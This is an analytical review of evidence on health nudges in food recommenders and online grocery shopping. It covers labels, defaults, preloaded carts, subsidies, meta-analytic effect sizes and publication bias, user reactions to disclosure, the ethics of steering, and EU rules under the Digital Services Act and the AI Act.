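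The people who disliked the app most had probably stopped using it before the final questionnaire. The true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the 95 people who left liked the meals, to 88%, if all of them did. The 59% among those who stayed is a poor guide to how satisfied ordinary users would be. The study also had no control group with the ordinary menu, so we can't tell whether health weighting drove people away or whether they tired of a research app during a pandemic. Drop-out on this scale is common in digital health studies.

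The 41 also filled in the diet questionnaire again. The number getting much of their fat from meat and fish seems to have fallen from 17 to 13, while the number for fats and spreads rose from 7 to 10. Changes this small can't show that the recommender improved anyone's diet, especially among people who had volunteered because they were interested in healthy eating.

### Ten thousand orders that nobody ate

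A much larger study from 2026 is weaker evidence about real meals than its publicity suggests. *A Tiny Label on a Fast-Food Menu Changed What 10,000 People Ordered* (Vartan, 2026) describes an experiment by Reimold and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. More than 10,000 American adults each picked one main item from a simulated menu of 16, modelled on a popular fast-food chain, without paying for or receiving anything.

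The labels were about climate rather than health. In the control group, whose menu had only QR codes, 53% picked an item with a high climate impact. The share was 45% with a "high climate impact" label on those items, and 46% when every item had a climate grade next to a scale of all possible grades. A label that gave the climate damage in dollars had no significant effect, perhaps because people did not know whether the amount was large.

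With so many participants, the reduction of eight percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the average nutrition score of the chosen items did not differ significantly between the groups, so steering people away from beef did not lead them to healthier food on this menu. The study also recorded only one choice per person, so even with its large sample it can't show whether the label would still work on the next visit.

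### Carts that families paid for

Researchers have repeatedly tested filling online carts with healthy food in advance, using real groceries. The University at Buffalo (2025) describes a four-week pilot trial with 69 families of young children, in which at least one parent was overweight. For two weeks, every family received four healthy recipes a week (three dinners and a bonus recipe), chosen to suit its tastes. For half of the families, the researchers also loaded the ingredients into their carts on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Families could remove anything they did not want and paid for the groceries themselves.

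The nutritional quality of purchases improved significantly more in the families with preloaded carts than in those with recipes alone. Both groups had the same recipes, so the comparison isolates the effect of the preloaded cart. A recipe site could do something similar with a button that fills a basket. But the announcement doesn't include the size of the improvement, Instacart supported the study, and two weeks of recipes is still a short time.

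Spending on groceries fell in both groups. The researchers suspect that filling in forms about their purchases made people notice what they were spending. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the preloaded carts with saving families money.

Earlier studies had similar results. *Feasibility and implementation of a grocery shopping intervention for adults* summarises three pilot studies by Coffino and colleagues, who compared prefilled carts with nutrition education. Students chose more nutritious food with a prefilled cart in a hypothetical task, and so did food pantry users in a single shopping session. In a third study, also with food pantry users, the advantage lasted five weeks. Defaults may keep working because people don't have to remember a lesson or make a fresh effort each time.

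### A reminder or a discount?

Although price changes are not nudges, their effects are a useful benchmark for those of light prompts. *Subsidies, text reminders may be associated with increased online fruit and vegetable spending* (Wong, 2026) reports that, in a 2026 trial, people with diabetes and obesity who received a subsidy for healthy food spent a larger share of their grocery money on it. The trial appears to be one that the University of Pennsylvania ran with Instacart. According to its registration, as reproduced by Syfrah, the subsidy was $160 a month. Some participants got text messages stating how much of the subsidy was left, and some saw a rearranged shop in which items suitable for diabetics came first and less healthy ones were harder to see.

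*Penn researchers launch Penn Medicine Food Market Study*, a page by CHIBE, the university's behavioural economics centre, says that every participant received a weekly text reminder to shop. The trial therefore can't show what a reminder does by itself, but it does show what money adds to one. The Israeli newspaper Maariv reports a substantial difference between people who received the subsidy and those who only saw the products on the screen.

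A strong nudge can work as well as a discount, at least in an experiment. *Effect of Financial Incentives and Default Options on Food Choices of Adults* tested a 50% discount on fruit and vegetables, a prefilled cart, and both together in an experimental online shop, with adults who had received food benefits. TechTarget reports that 93.4% of people with a prefilled cart bought items from it, as did 95.5% of those who also had the discount. In the other groups, about half bought the same items. However, this measure overstates the effect of the prefilled cart because it counts anyone who leaves even one item in the cart as a success.

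Price and presentation can also reinforce each other. In *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2020) ran a field experiment with low-income grocery shoppers. They let some shoppers choose their type of subsidy and introduced a waiting period before the shopping trip to get people thinking about what to buy. Together, these changes raised healthy purchases by 61% compared with a subsidy that offered no choice.

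*Efficiency of In-Store Interventions to Impact Customers to Purchase Healthier Food*, a meta-analysis of experiments in real grocery stores, found that the interventions had a relatively small effect overall. It concluded that discounts, alone or with in-store promotion, were the most promising way to sell more healthy food. Recommenders usually can't set prices, so their designers are probably limited to interventions with smaller effects.

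### How big is the average nudge?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. To put different outcomes on one scale, it usually expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If d is 0.5, the average person with the nudge makes healthier choices than 69% of those without it. If d is 0, the figure is 50%.

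Cadario and Chandon's 2020 analysis of healthy eating nudges is the most relevant here because it includes only field experiments, in places such as canteens, restaurants and shops. Across 299 effect sizes, the average d was 0.23. The average was 0.12 for cognitive nudges, such as labels and better visibility; 0.24 for affective nudges; and 0.39 for behavioural nudges, such as convenience and smaller portions.

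They translate the overall effect into 124 kcal a day, and the three types into 64, 129 and 209 kcal. Each figure is about 537 times its d, so these are conversions of average effects, not measured reductions in what people ate over a day.

Two of their findings are encouraging. Effects did not depend on how long a study ran, and they were about the same for the food people selected as for the food they ate. However, comparing short studies with long ones is weaker evidence of lasting effects than following the same people over time, since researchers may choose more durable nudges for long studies. The second finding may not carry over to recipes, because people in a canteen eat what they select within minutes, while people who choose a recipe still have to shop for it and cook it.

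Other summaries give larger numbers. Forberger and colleagues cite a review by Hummel and Maedche in which the median nudge changed behaviour by 21%. Defaults were the most effective, with a median of 50%, but only 62% of all the nudges had a statistically significant effect. *Online Pilot Grocery Intervention among Rural and Urban Residents* cites a meta-analysis in which nudges raised healthier consumption by 15% on average. These are relative changes, which are hard to compare without the starting rates.

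The best-known analysis is *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022), which covers more than 200 publications on choice architecture in fields from food to finance, with over two million participants. In its corrected version, the average effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.43, and food choices respond more strongly than other behaviour. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and estimated an average of only 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

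| Analysis | Type of nudge | Average d | Share of the baseline group that the average nudged person outdoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadario and Chandon | Healthy eating, all types | 0.23 | 59% |
| Cadario and Chandon | Labels and visibility | 0.12 | 55% |
| Cadario and Chandon | Appeals to feelings | 0.24 | 59% |
| Cadario and Chandon | Convenience and size | 0.39 | 65% |
| Mertens and colleagues | All fields | 0.43 | 67% |
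| Maier and colleagues | Same data, corrected for publication bias | 0.04 | 52% |

### How missing studies inflate an average

Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found an effect, and journals are more likely to publish it. As an invented example, suppose a nudge has a true effect of d = 0.1 and many teams test it with 50 people per group. Their estimates have a standard error of about 0.2, so only results above about 0.39 are significant, and roughly 7% of the teams get one. If journals publish only those results, the average published effect is 0.48, nearly five times the true effect.

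If the nudge did nothing, the few studies that got publishable results by chance would still average 0.47, so a reader of the published studies couldn't distinguish a useless nudge from a slightly useful one. If journals also published one in ten of the other results, the average for the slightly useful nudge would fall to 0.25, which is still far too high.

Statisticians suspect that some results are missing when small studies report larger effects than big ones, or when many p-values fall just below 0.05 and few just above. Maier and colleagues fitted a range of models, some with a real effect and some without, and with different assumptions about which results go unpublished. They then averaged the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that fitted the data better. Their estimate is low partly because some of the models assume an average effect of exactly zero.

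Mertens and colleagues had already found signs of publication bias. In their own check, assuming moderate bias reduced the average effect to about 0.31, and assuming severe bias reduced it to almost nothing. Both teams therefore agreed that the literature is biased but disagreed about how much. Two other letters criticised the analysis, including *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* by Szaszi and colleagues. In their reply, Mertens and colleagues turned to when and for whom nudges work.

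That is a better question than whether nudging works in general, because an average over defaults for pension savings, letters about unpaid tax and photographs of salad does not describe any one of them. Maier and colleagues found that effects still varied widely in most fields, including food, after the correction, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero.

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos avoided publication bias, instead of correcting for it, by obtaining the complete records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made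 worse by small samples. Few of these trials involved food, and many used letters or emails, so the figures are better evidence of bias in published nudge research than of how well nudges work on recipe sites.

### What this means for the recommender experiments

Many of the recommender studies are small enough for this to be a serious concern. With 60 people per group, as in the 2025 experiment on labels and explanations, an effect has to reach about d = 0.36 to be significant. The traffic-light label in that study had an effect of about 0.55, and the label with a lesson in *Boosting Health?* had an effect of a little under 0.5. Both are at least three times the 0.12 that Cadario and Chandon found for labels and visibility in the field.

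If a label on a recipe site had an effect of 0.12, it would improve the average FSA score by about 0.2 points instead of 0.7. A 0.2-point improvement means that one nutrient would be one colour better in every fifth dish. This estimate is pessimistic because a label next to each of six recipes is easier to notice than a poster in a canteen, but it is a reasonable guess at the effect on a real site.

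The rate of positive results is also suspiciously high. Forberger and colleagues classify 68 of the 94 user evaluations in their review as positive, but a study with 60 people per group has only about a 24% chance of finding a significant result if the true effect is 0.23 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because they also count descriptive results as positive and did not assess study quality. Still, either digital nudges are much stronger than those in canteens or some unsuccessful results are missing from the review.

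Nyborg-Christensen's master's thesis is the largest of the recipe search studies and the one with a null result. It is in a public university archive, so a reader who looked only at journals and conference papers would miss it.

However, publication bias can't explain everything, because it mainly distorts small studies and some of the food experiments are large. Bianchi and colleagues tested reordering with 9,003 participants and Koutoukidis and colleagues tested it with 1,088, and both trials found clear benefits. Putting healthier options first in a long list therefore seems to have a real effect on what people choose on a screen.

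### From the click to the diet

A nudge can lose some of its effect at each of the several steps between clicking on a healthy recipe and having a healthier body.

Nudges may lose only a modest part of their effect when people are hungry and paying for real meals. In Bianchi and colleagues' simulation, putting the lightest dishes first within each menu cut the energy in the average order by 6.4%. The British restaurant chain that reordered its menu on a real delivery platform cut it by 4.7%, although it also used other nudges that should have increased the effect.

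Recipes involve more steps than takeaways because people have to buy the ingredients and find the time and energy to cook. None of the recipe experiments checked whether participants did either. People also adapt recipes, so a soup that scored well for salt may become saltier when someone adds a stock cube and cheese. The preloaded carts in the Buffalo trial remove the shopping step, which may be why the approach looks promising.

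Purchase data can also overstate changes in what people eat. In *Buying health*, a subsidy significantly increased spending on vegetables, but not the amount people ate or threw away. People may have bought more expensive vegetables, or eaten the extra ones after the study ended.

Self-reported diets can also mislead. Persaud, Ul Haq and Buadu (2025), in *Voucher for healthy foods and diabetes control*, gave people a monthly food voucher. Among those who received it, 44.7% reported eating vegetables at least twice a day, against 21.5% of those who did not, and for fruit the figures were 42.6% and 22.7%. But blood levels of beta-carotene and vitamin C, which usually rise when people eat more fruit and vegetables, hardly differed between the two groups. Perhaps people who received free food felt obliged to report eating well, or the extra amounts were too small for a blood test to detect.

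Preiner and colleagues suggest that ordering a healthy lunch one day might make people feel entitled to a treat the next, though they can't confirm this from their data. Even if that doesn't happen, a recipe site influences only some meals. Suppose someone picks four recipes a week there, cooks two of them and eats 14 lunches and dinners. If a label improves each recipe by 0.7 FSA points, the average over those 14 meals improves by 2/14 × 0.7 = 0.1 points. With the more cautious estimate of 0.2 points per recipe, it improves by 0.03.

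Some interventions stronger than a recipe list have failed to improve health through diet. In *Produce prescription subsidy for patients with diabetes* (2026), Drake, Buckman and Brucker followed 1,450 patients who received a subsidy for fruit and vegetables and 705 who received usual care. After 12 months, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, was 0.20 percentage points worse in the subsidy group. Blood pressure and body mass index did not differ significantly. The voucher trial by Persaud and colleagues also found no effect on HbA1c. Both trials involved people who already had diabetes. Preventing weight gain in healthy people may be easier than reversing a disease, but showing that would take years, and the longest of the recommender studies lasted seven weeks.

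## Do users object to being steered, and should they be told?

A nudge can fail because people resist it. They may expect the healthy dish to taste worse, or resent being steered and go to another site. Telling them about the nudge seems fairer than hiding it, but it might make more of them resist. Most experiments on these reactions have tested defaults, and few have involved food that people paid for.

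### The belief that healthy food tastes worse

Raghunathan, Naylor and Hoyer (2006), in *The Unhealthy = Tasty Intuition and Its Effects on Taste Inferences*, report four experiments in which they gave people information about how healthy a food was. The less healthy it seemed, the better people expected it to taste and the more they enjoyed eating it. In ISBInsight, the Indian School of Business's magazine, Raghunathan gives the example of the McLean, a leaner burger that McDonald's withdrew within a year. It had done better in blind taste tests, so he suspects the name put people off, although new products fail for many reasons.

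Information does not seem to correct the belief that unhealthy food is tastier. FoodNavigator's *Is it possible to change the belief that unhealthy food is tastier?* (2015) describes experiments in which people got yoghurts with different amounts of fat and sugar. Even when they had nutrition information meant to steer them to the healthier yoghurt, most chose the less healthy one and thought it tasted better. But the belief may not be universal. Haasova and Florack (2019) call the research mixed and note that the original evidence came from the United States.

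This problem mainly affects explicit nudges. A label that marks a curry as healthy may also make it sound bland, whereas moving the curry up the list doesn't describe it. The recipe experiments with labels found no clear drop in average satisfaction, but the participants didn't eat anything. Raghunathan and colleagues found that part of the effect occurred while people were eating, which a questionnaire filled in before cooking cannot detect.

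### Avoiding the healthy default

People can also avoid a nudge by going elsewhere, which Colby, Li and Chapman (2020) call the dodge effect in *Dodging dietary defaults*. Their meal-kit experiment is close to what a recipe site might do. They showed 927 people two companies that deliver ingredients and recipes, Blue Apron and HelloFresh. One company had preselected three healthy dinners for the first week and the other had preselected three unhealthy ones, but people could change them. Participants then chose which company they would like a free month of meals from, and one of them won the meals.

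People ended up with about 2.3 healthy dinners out of three when the preselected dinners were healthy, and about 0.4 when they were not. But only 33.3% chose Blue Apron when its default was healthy, compared with 47.5% when it was unhealthy. Averaged over the two companies, 43% picked the one with the healthy default, instead of the 50% expected if defaults didn't affect which company people chose.

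These figures suggest, roughly, that if two companies had 50 customers each and one switched to healthy defaults, it would lose about seven customers, or 14%. Across all 100 people, the average number of healthy dinners would rise from 0.36 to about 1.2, compared with 1.34 if nobody had left. Most of the health benefit would therefore remain, assuming that the people who leave are otherwise like those who stay. Colby and colleagues estimated the dodge effect at 27% of the default effect, averaged over their studies, by comparing how far each effect moved people from an even split.

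In another of their studies, people imagined ordering at a McDonald's where the default burger was either beef or turkey. People were less willing to return if the default was turkey (4.91 on a seven-point scale, against 5.26 for beef). The gap was larger among those who accepted the default (4.70 against 5.28), and there was no significant difference among those who asked for the other burger. Perhaps people accept the turkey without much thought and then blame the restaurant when they don't enjoy it. People offered turkey by default did not feel more conflicted about what to order, so asking how the choice felt can miss a later loss of customers.

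Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. A campus shop sold 14 coffee mugs in two weeks with free M&M's inside, and 8 in two weeks with fruit and nuts. However, the mugs with fruit and nuts sold about as well as empty mugs had before the study, so the sweets seem to have attracted buyers rather than the healthy snack driving them away. In an imaginary choice between restaurants, people returned to the one with the healthy default 46% of the time, only slightly below half.

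Users can leave a recipe site with one click, so people avoiding nudges could matter more there than in a school canteen, where they have few alternatives. If the people who dislike healthy defaults leave, the remaining users will choose healthier food on average, which could mislead the site's owner into thinking the nudge is more effective than it is. People probably avoid a new ranking less than a preselected dish because they are less likely to notice it.

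People should be less likely to dodge a nudge that fits what they already want. The LSE describes research in which participants were given a healthy or an indulgent goal before choosing between snacks, and concludes that a default has to match a person's goals to be truly effective. *Designing plant-based defaults to maximize uptake while minimizing reactance*, a registered trial by researchers at Stanford, Exeter and the non-profit Greener By Default, compares four ways of making a plant-based lunch the default. It measures how many people accept each one and how much it annoys them. The researchers planned to run the trial in July and August 2026, and the registration gives no results.

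### Do people feel manipulated?

General surveys suggest that most people approve of nudges. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, cite surveys in which a solid majority of Europeans and Americans supported nudges, and supported open ones more than hidden ones. But "nudge" is a broad term. Sunstein (2024), whose own survey asks whether people like nudges, includes reminders, warnings and GPS directions. Someone can approve of all of these and still object when a site moves a favourite lasagne to the second page without telling them.

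In their 2020 survey of digital nudging, Jesse and Jannach found no recommender study that had asked participants whether they felt manipulated or coerced, and they advised researchers always to check. Jesse and colleagues did not ask people whether they felt pushed in their food study a year later, and no published food recommender study seems to have asked this directly.

The nearest evidence comes from recommenders that promote certain items to make recommendations fairer. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) reports that some users worried such a system would manipulate them towards its own goal, partly because people disagree about what is fair. Several wanted to know when a system was doing this, so that they could choose between fair and personalised recommendations. People disagree about healthy eating too, so users may well object to food recommenders for the same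 reason. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* cites earlier research in which cues placed next to recommendations could lower people's opinion of the system and their intention to keep using it.

### Does telling people weaken the nudge?

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges of this kind "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, a site that tells users about a nudge will usually weaken it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this on end-of-life care rather than food. They asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form that tells doctors which treatments someone wants when they are dying and can't speak for themselves. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form came with one option already ticked, either the one that prolongs life or the one that avoids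 discomfort.

Half of the participants learned about the defaults before they filled in the form, and the others learned afterwards. Everyone then completed the form again with nothing ticked in advance.

| | Chose comfort, with comfort ticked | Chose comfort, with prolonging life ticked | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
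| Second form, nothing ticked, warned after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that the default still works when people are told about it. It did, but its effect was about two fifths smaller with the warning, and only one of the five treatments then had a significant effect by itself. The study was also too small to establish whether the drop was real. The paper gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027, but its percentages fit four groups of 104 to 133 people, or 486 in all. With groups of that size, a seven-point difference between warned and unwarned people could easily be chance.

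Defaults had no effect on a more general question, whether people wanted to live as long as possible or avoid suffering. About 80% chose to avoid suffering, whichever option was preselected. Strong preferences seem to protect people from a default better than a warning does, and this probably also holds for someone who knows they want pizza.

In a field experiment at a Dutch hospital's take-away counter, Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues (2019, *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*) moved the fruit from behind the counter to next to the till. Sales rose from 90 pieces in the week before to 156. Five weeks later they repeated the nudge with a sign, "We help you make healthy choices", and sold 164 pieces, so disclosing the nudge apparently did not weaken its effect.

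But it isn't clear that the nudge worked. In the four weeks between the two nudge weeks, with the fruit back behind the counter, weekly sales ranged from 90 to 140. Cheung and colleagues compare fruit with confectionery, and fruit made up 54% of the two in both nudge weeks but 57% and 60% in two of the weeks without a nudge. Some customers may have kept up a new habit, or demand for fruit may vary that much. If the nudge had no effect, the study can't show whether a sign would weaken a nudge that works.

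### What the replications have in common

Bruns and colleagues combined 117 comparisons of open and hidden nudges from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Open nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This advantage is doubtful, because different corrections for publication bias produce estimates ranging from −0.09 to 0.40, and it disappears in the studies that also had a group without a nudge. But the data do not support Bovens's fear that disclosure weakens nudges. Choice satisfaction was on average 0.08 standard deviations lower with disclosure across six comparisons (interval −0.20 to 0.05), so a large loss is unlikely.

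Defaults account for 88% of these comparisons, and only two of the comparisons come from real-world settings, apparently both from the Dutch take-away. The study most like a recommender is by Zhuo and colleagues, in which an online shop listed products by carbon footprint. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports that telling people about the order did not change what they chose. That is encouraging for a site that wants to disclose a health ranking, though it is a single experiment about the climate.

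Michaelsen also gives reasons to distrust the reassuring pattern. Many participants did not take in the disclosure, and in several studies half or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about it. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option when there was no message, and just under 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. Similar results are not surprising if the open and hidden versions look nearly the same to participants. A message can also be a nudge itself, and Paunov and colleagues found that one of their disclosure messages changed behaviour more than the default it disclosed.

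Disclosure did reduce donations in a study by Gråd and colleagues, where the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. It poses a further problem for food, because a site has to mention health to disclose a health ranking, and some people will then expect the top dishes to taste worse. Experiments on donations or medical forms cannot detect this effect.

Explaining a default beforehand seems to affect trust more than choices. The American Marketing Association describes experiments in which people considered a default more ethical if whoever set it explained the reason beforehand, and were more willing to deal with that person again. This was true even when the reason was to make money. Their choices did not change, so a notice may improve a company's reputation without protecting its customers.

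### Is it right to steer people at all?

Defenders of nudges point out that a site has to list its recipes in some order. Ranking by popularity also steers people, usually towards slightly less healthy dishes, and sites don't ask users' permission for it. Ranking by health replaces one influence with another, and users can still scroll down to less healthy dishes.

Critics answer that an ordering that happens to affect people's behaviour differs from one designed to change it. Michaelsen summarises their objection as one about manipulation, because an influence that works outside people's awareness bypasses their judgement, and the freedom to refuse means little to someone who doesn't know there is anything to refuse. In the experiment that combined a default with a social message, most people took the recommended recipe, but few mentioned the recommendation when explaining their choice.

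The defenders' argument shows that a health ranking is no worse than a popularity ranking, but it doesn't justify hiding the health ranking. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, a House of Lords committee proposed in 2011 that whoever uses a nudge should ideally say so directly, but that it is enough if a perceptive person could notice it. A traffic-light label easily meets this standard, but an undisclosed health ranking doesn't, because even a perceptive user can't tell what the list would otherwise have looked like. Michaelsen argues that people need to know that a nudge is present and what it aims to do. One line above the list, such as "Healthier recipes first", would tell users both, and a button to sort by rating instead would make the nudge easy to refuse.

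A harder objection is that somebody else decides what is healthy for the user. A ranking by FSA score may suit a person with diabetes poorly, and it favours lean dishes even for someone trying to gain weight after an illness. The system could personalise the health score, but it would then need sensitive data and might still misjudge what the person needs.

Asking people is simpler. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender should learn what people want their preferences to be. Someone who loves crisps may wish they didn't, and would welcome a system that helped. On this view, it would be a mistake to forbid recommenders from changing tastes, because many users would agree to it. Colby and colleagues note that people who sign up for help are unlikely to avoid it, but a nudge for volunteers doesn't help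 anyone else, and those who volunteer may already eat better than average.

### Deception, boosts and profit

Some of the strongest results came from dishonest nudges. Starke and colleagues made unhealthy dishes look worse and used photographs of other people's cooking for some of the healthy ones. Jesse and colleagues invented the 90% approval figure in their experiment. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that support patients, lists truthfulness among its conditions for an acceptable nudge. Its example of manipulation is almost the same as the message Jesse and colleagues used: "90% of patients like you never skip their exercise."

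Researchers can defend such inventions in an experiment, where they need to control what people see. A real site could use true figures and its own photographs, but it might lose part of the effect. True approval figures might also steer users toward less healthy dishes, since users on Allrecipes rate those slightly higher.

Boosts avoid most of these objections. People who learn to read a traffic-light label know why they are being taught, can use the skill in any shop, and can still choose pizza. But learning takes effort, the people who care least about health are the least likely to make that effort, and the skill may not last. Boosts also leave open who defines health, because someone has to choose the limits for each colour.

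The same techniques also sell unhealthy food. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) makes the general point that the mechanisms behind a benign nudge can also be used to manipulate or exploit people, and that conversational systems may be more persuasive still. Jesse and Jannach mention airline websites that nudge customers into buying extras, and recommenders that weigh the seller's profit against the customer's interest. A delivery app could preselect a large portion of fries as easily as a side salad. If healthy defaults drive some customers away, as in the meal-kit study, the company also has a commercial reason to preselect the fries. Disclosure would be a weak defence, because people followed a default even after learning that somebody profited from it.

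### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws are relevant here: the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, and the AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025. Neither mentions healthy eating nudges.

The Digital Services Act's rules on recommenders cover online platforms, which store content for their users and show it to the public. These include recipe sites where users upload recipes and delivery apps that carry restaurants' menus, but generally not supermarkets that sell only their own stock. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover are mostly exempt.

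- **Transparency (Article 27).** A platform has to explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria its recommender uses and why they matter. It also has to list any options users have to change them. If there are several ways to order the list, users must be able to switch easily from the list itself.
- **Deceptive design (Article 25).** A platform may not design its pages in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.
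- **An option without profiling (Article 38).** Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their tastes.

A platform that gives health real weight in its ranking therefore has to say so, but only in its terms and conditions, which few people read. Critics of hidden nudges would want a line of text above the list itself. A user could also opt out of profiling and still get the healthier order, because ranking the same recipes by FSA score for everyone uses no personal data.

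An honest health ranking or label probably does not breach Article 25. The act's preamble mainly addresses designs that benefit the platform at the user's expense. But the article does not exempt well-intentioned designs, so a site that preselected salads and hid the way to change them could breach it. Article 25 does not apply to practices covered by the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices. That directive bans false consumer endorsements, so a shop that invented an approval figure to sell a dish would probably break the law even if the dish was healthy. Selling a meal with a photograph of a different one could also count as misleading.

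The AI Act does not ban a recommender from moving lentil soup up the list. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these seriously distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Reaching the last mile?* treats fabricated social proof as manipulation banned by the act, but a false claim that leads someone to eat a salad would hardly cause significant harm. A fixed rule such as sorting by FSA score may not count as AI under the act.

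An app that used deceptive messages to push low-calorie meals on someone with an eating disorder would be more worrying, because it could plausibly cause serious harm. The act separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The harm requirement also makes the ban hard to use against apps that steer people to burgers for profit, because one burger does little damage and the harm from hundreds builds up over years.
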